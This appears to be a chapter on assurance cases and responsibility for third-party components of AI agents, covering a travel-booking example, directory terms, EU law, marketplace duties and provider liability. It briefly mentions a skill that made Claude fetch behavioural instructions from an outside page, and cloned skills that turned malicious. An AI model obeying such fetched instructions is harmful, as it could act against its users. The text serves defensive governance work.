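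This procedure starts only if the operator knows about the change. If the developer updates the model without notice, the agency may not know either. The agency can ask the developer for a fixed version and record the version that the developer reports for each booking. Without such a record, the operator has to rely on drift monitoring, which could take two weeks to detect that the rate of unaffordable proposals had doubled. The passport would remain protected during that time, but the operator would have no valid evidence for its spending claim.

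## Who answers for each assumption

Suppose a developer updates the model behind the booking agent without notice. The travel agency expected the developer to announce such a change, and the operator expected the agency to check for one, but neither the developer nor the agency had agreed to do so. The evidence for the spending claim is now no longer valid. Each assumption in an assurance case therefore needs a named owner, who keeps it true and warns the others when it stops being true. The case should also record who supplies the evidence and who pays if the assumption fails, because these can be different parties.

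The owner of an assumption has to be a person or an organisation. Ciliberto and colleagues point out that the law doesn't generally recognise an AI agent as a legal person that must answer for a breach, although the people or companies behind it may be liable.

### Four treatments of an assumption

Ciliberto and colleagues arrange the conditions behind a guarantee in a tree and give each condition one or more of four treatments:

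- proof: a mathematical argument derives the condition from stated premises;
- assigned responsibility: a named party commits to keeping the condition true;
- mitigation: tests, independent checks or monitoring make a failure less likely or less harmful;
- accepted risk: the parties know that the condition may fail, or that the protection has a gap, and agree to go ahead.

After a claim is proved, someone still has to check the proof's premises. Let J be the set of payment instructions sent so far, and s the set recorded in the host's register. The host needs J ⊆ s at all times, so that its budget counts every instruction that a company might still charge. Ciliberto and colleagues prove this from two premises. First, only the payment routine can change the register, and it never deletes or alters an entry. Second, only that routine can send an instruction, and it records the instruction in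 the register before sending it. Each new instruction therefore joins s before it joins J, so if J ⊆ s holds before a payment, it continues to hold.

The second premise is true only if the payment companies reject instructions that lack the host's key. No proof about the host's software can establish that, so the companies have to answer for it.

The table applies the four treatments to the travel platform.

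| Assumption | Treatment | Who answers for it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials: only the host's payment routine can send instructions | Proof, with its premises assigned | The host for protecting the key and register; the payment companies for rejecting other instructions | Someone steals the key |
| Charge limits: no company charges more than an instruction allows | Assigned and mitigated | The payment companies; the host compares their statements with its register | The host finds an overcharge only afterwards |
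| Hotel confirmations: a confirmed room stays available until the confirmation expires | Assigned and mitigated | The hotel for holding the room; the host for checking the reply | The hotel gives the room to someone else |
| Definition of harm: the two claims cover what the family wants to prevent | Accepted risk | The operator and the family | The trip is within budget but unusable |

The hotel row combines several conditions that different parties are responsible for. The booking service has to send only replies that its specification permits, such as a confirmation for the right dates at no more than the requested price. The host has to authenticate each reply and attach it to the right request. The hotel then has to hold the room. If the family arrives and finds no room, the operator can check these conditions one by one. A correct signature on the confirmation would rule out forgery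 by the booking service, but the hotel would still be responsible for holding the room.

Assigning responsibility for an assumption requires the owner's agreement. The platform's case assumes that the consulate won't share the passport, but the consulate has promised the platform nothing. This is an accepted risk, even if the operator lists the consulate as the owner. The operator can't reasonably accept that risk on the family's behalf, so the family should know about it before handing over the passport. People outside the agreement have no such chance to consider the risk beforehand. Ciliberto and colleagues warn that an agreement can serve both its parties while harming others, and they suggest that some agreements might need extra approval or disclosure.

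Naming an owner also doesn't replace evidence. If a payment company agrees to refund every overcharge, the family knows who will pay, but the operator has learned nothing about how often overcharges happen.

### What directories ask of providers

OpenAI, Anthropic and the MCP project each run a directory of components. Their published terms show how they divide responsibility in late 2026.

| Directory | What the directory's operator checks | What the provider supplies | Who bears the remaining risk |
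|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Submissions before publication, with automatic scans of skills | Verified identity, privacy policy, tool descriptions and labels, a demo account where users must log in | Users and providers |
| Anthropic | An automatic scan of each server; a test of every tool for the "Verified" label | Contact details, documentation, a test account, three working examples, a privacy policy where relevant | Users and providers |
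| MCP Registry | Whether the publisher controls the name it uses | A description of the server and proof of control over its name | Users |

OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* require each MCP tool to carry three labels: whether it only reads data, whether its effects could be destructive or irreversible, and whether it reaches open-ended destinations such as the public web. The provider must expose each operation separately for review, so it can't hide extra operations behind one general-purpose tool. A host could use the labels to request confirmation before every irreversible action. OpenAI cautions that the labels don't replace that confirmation or any permission checks.

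OpenAI's *Service terms* of November 2026 state that the company hasn't verified third-party apps and that people use them at their own risk. OpenAI takes no responsibility for data once another company's app has received it. Users are responsible for purchases that OpenAI's agents make for them, and must take up any errors with their bank or payment provider.

The provider takes on most of the rest. Under OpenAI's *App Developer Terms* of December 2025, the provider is solely responsible for its app, including updates, and must tell OpenAI promptly about any vulnerability or breach. It must also cover OpenAI's losses from other people's claims about the app. The terms state no maximum for that duty but limit OpenAI's total liability under the agreement to $100.

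Anthropic's directory gives more information about the level of review. It labels new servers "Community" by default, and an automatic assessment selects some of the most useful ones for closer review. Reviewers then test each tool before the server can become "Verified". A rarely used server with access to private files might therefore never receive the closer review. Once a user connects a Community server, its tools get the same access as any other server's. Anthropic warns that verification isn't a security audit and that the developer can change the tools afterwards.

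Some of Anthropic's rules address known attacks. Anthropic prohibits software that directs Claude to fetch behavioural instructions from outside sources, which is what AIR's web-design skill did. A reviewer who noticed the link could use this rule to reject the skill while its outside page was still harmless. Under its directory terms, Anthropic may test a component at any time but has no obligation to monitor it. The provider must compensate Anthropic for claims related to the component, and accept and investigate reports of vulnerabilities.

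Anthropic takes responsibility for one item in the travel platform's table by storing the credentials for remote connectors in its own encrypted vault. Extensions that run on the user's computer store their credentials on that computer. An operator naming an owner for credentials therefore has to name one for each type of component.

The MCP Registry offers the least assurance. Model Context Protocol, the project behind it, checks that a publisher controls its name but leaves code scanning to others. Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy* advises users to assume "minimal-to-no moderation". The maintainers remove malware, but not servers with security vulnerabilities. They mark a removed server's entry as deleted, and directories that copied the entry have to act on that mark themselves. The registry's terms, published at its launch (Model Context Protocol, 2025), provide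 it "as is" and recommend that users evaluate each server before using it.

These rules are reasonable for a public catalogue, but they don't produce a component case. None of them requires a safety claim with a harm threshold, the number of failures in testing or a list of open defeaters. A general warning to connect only to trusted developers doesn't identify what might fail, so it doesn't give users enough information to accept a risk in Ciliberto and colleagues' sense.

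Both companies also exclude some components that would need the strongest assurance cases. OpenAI prohibits plugins that transfer money or collect government identifiers, and Anthropic prohibits software that carries out financial transactions for users unless Anthropic has agreed in writing. The travel platform's payment servers probably wouldn't qualify for either directory, so the operator would have to negotiate its own terms with the payment companies. It couldn't rely on compensation that providers promised to OpenAI or Anthropic.

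### Duties under European law

Article 25 of the European Union's 2024 AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The provider of such a system and any company that supplies a component for it must have a written agreement specifying the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act.

The article exempts suppliers that publish their tools or components under a free and open-source licence, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. An amendment postponed the start of the Act's high-risk rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products, such as lifts, that other EU safety laws regulate.

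Article 25 of the EU AI Act wouldn't apply to the travel platform, because arranging a family holiday isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses. A recruitment platform that used a commercial plugin to rank applicants would need an agreement with the plugin's provider. If the plugin were free and open-source, the platform would keep all its own duties but couldn't use Article 25 to demand the developer's help.

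The Cyber Resilience Act applies to hardware and software products, whatever their level of AI risk. Under Article 13, a manufacturer must exercise due diligence when it builds third-party components into its product, including free software that nobody sells. Depending on the risk, this might mean checking a component's history of security updates, searching databases of known vulnerabilities or running extra tests. Most of the Act's duties apply from 11 December 2027.

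This law would cover an agent application that a company sells for installation on computers, along with its built-in plugins. A plugin sold separately can itself be a product, whose manufacturer has its own duties. The law covers a remote service only if the manufacturer is responsible for the service's software and the product needs the service for one of its functions. This usually excludes another company's independent MCP server. The due diligence duty concerns components that the manufacturer integrates, so it may not extend to a plugin that a user adds later.

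The AI Act requires risk management and technical documentation for high-risk systems, and the Cyber Resilience Act requires a cybersecurity risk assessment, but neither law requires an assurance case. A company could use an assurance case to organise this material, but it could also comply with separate documents that never connect the evidence to a claim.

### Minimum duties for marketplaces

A marketplace that only lists other people's components may fall outside both duties. In *If an Agent Extension Can Act as You, Marketplaces Need Minimum Duties*, Bouzoukas (2026) proposes that regulators focus on marketplaces directly. He imagines a finance team that installs an extension to reconcile invoices. A week later, a supplier calls because the automation has forwarded a confidential attachment. Nobody can tell which extension ran or what it sent, and the marketplace doesn't know whether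 the extension changed after installation.

Under the proposal, every marketplace would have to:

- verify publishers' signatures and track versions;
- disclose each extension's access in plain language, and by default grant only what it needs;
- restrict sensitive actions by default;
- give users a readable record of what ran, what access it used and what changed;
- be able to disable an extension quickly, so that it stops running;
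- remove abusive extensions within a stated time and notify affected users.

Marketplaces would publish what share of their extensions have verified publishers and clear disclosures, and how long they typically take to disable or remove an extension. Bouzoukas accepts that marketplaces could manipulate these figures, so independent reviewers would compare samples with the underlying records. Governments could introduce these duties through consumer protection law or make them a condition of public contracts.

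The last duty would go beyond the terms of OpenAI and Anthropic, which let the companies remove a component at any time but set no deadline for removal and include no commitment to notify the people who installed it. A deadline would need a carefully chosen starting point. Vercel and Microsoft removed the cloned Paperclip skills within 12 hours of hearing about them, but 22 days after the skills turned malicious. A marketplace should therefore also publish the time between a harmful change and its detection, if it can establish when the change happened.

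Some of the duties are harder to perform for remote components, because a marketplace can disconnect them but can't stop them from running. The activity records would also contain private information, so a marketplace that kept every argument of every call might create a new store of passport numbers that could be stolen.

Bouzoukas expects smaller marketplaces to manage these duties, and warns against turning them into a proprietary certificate that keeps competitors out. The article is an opinion piece with no estimate of the costs, and its argument doesn't cover small providers. A developer might spend a day preparing disclosures whether the plugin has 20 users or 20 million. If the developer earns nothing from the plugin, even a modest requirement might lead them to withdraw it or stop updating it.

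Marketplaces and hosts can take on much of this work instead by running the scans, keeping the records and building the stop control once for all components. Anthropic charges nothing for a listing, doesn't require a negotiated agreement and uses the same review process for everyone, so a large company can evidently offer free access to small developers. The promise to compensate the directory may deter a volunteer more than the paperwork, because a volunteer can't know how large a claim might be.

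The duties could also depend on a component's access. An itinerary skill with no network connection and no private data might need only a signature and a plain description. A component that can spend money would have to meet the full list of duties, whoever made it. Exempting all open-source software would be too broad, because open-source code that leaks a passport does as much harm as proprietary code that does. The Cyber Resilience Act's approach to integrated components is better, since a manufacturer that profits from an open-source component has to check it.

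### When the provider can't pay

Holding a provider responsible gives it a reason to be careful only if it has something to lose. Suppose a developer with 5,000 EUR makes a plugin that has a 1% chance of causing 1 million EUR of harm. A safeguard costing 1,000 EUR would remove the risk. The expected harm is 10,000 EUR, so the safeguard is worth buying. But the developer can lose at most 5,000 EUR, so its expected loss is only 50 EUR, and it won't buy the safeguard if it considers only money.

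The developer would need at least 100,000 EUR at stake for the safeguard to pay for itself. Few makers of free plugins could afford a deposit that large. Insurance could spread the cost, but an insurer would need to estimate the risk and check whether the developer took precautions. Both tasks would require much of the same evidence as the assurance case.

The host can often reduce the possible harm instead. If enforced limits capped the harm from the plugin at 2,000 EUR, the developer could pay for all of it. The expected harm would fall to 20 EUR, and the safeguard would no longer be worth its price. An operator that admits components from providers with little money should set limits according to what each provider could repay, and cover any remaining loss itself.

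Ciliberto and colleagues suggest automatic remedies for failures that records can establish. If a payment company charged 954 EUR on an instruction with a limit of 900 EUR, the host could find the 54 EUR excess in the company's statement and take it from a deposit. The parties would have to analyse this remedy as carefully as any other tool, since a faulty comparison could lead the host to take money from a company that had done nothing wrong.

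The same remedy wouldn't work for the passport, because no record on the platform would show that somebody at the consulate had copied it, and money can't make the information secret again.

### When the provider withholds evidence

A provider may be able to pay but refuse to show how its component works. If the travel agency won't identify the model behind its agent, the operator can't tell when the agent's test results expire. Unless an independent assessor or a sandbox can make up for the missing information, the operator has to narrow the spending claim and tell the family what it no longer covers.

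Strict penalties can make the problem worse. OpenAI requires providers to report vulnerabilities but may remove any app for any reason, so a provider that reports a fault can't be sure of keeping its listing. A provider might also avoid tests that could reveal faults it would have to disclose. The agreement between the platform and the agency could reduce this risk by treating disclosed faults more leniently than concealed ones. If the agency reports that its agent overlooks certain hotel taxes, the host would set money aside for them and the agent would keep its access. If the agency knew about the fault and said nothing, it would pay the whole overspend and lose the right to make bookings until an assessor examines the agent.

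Such terms are harder to get from a large payment company, which may offer every customer the same contract and disclose nothing more. The operator must then either find another supplier or rely on an assumption it can't check. If it stays with the company, the operator owns that assumption and should keep enough money in reserve to refund the family when a charge exceeds its limit.
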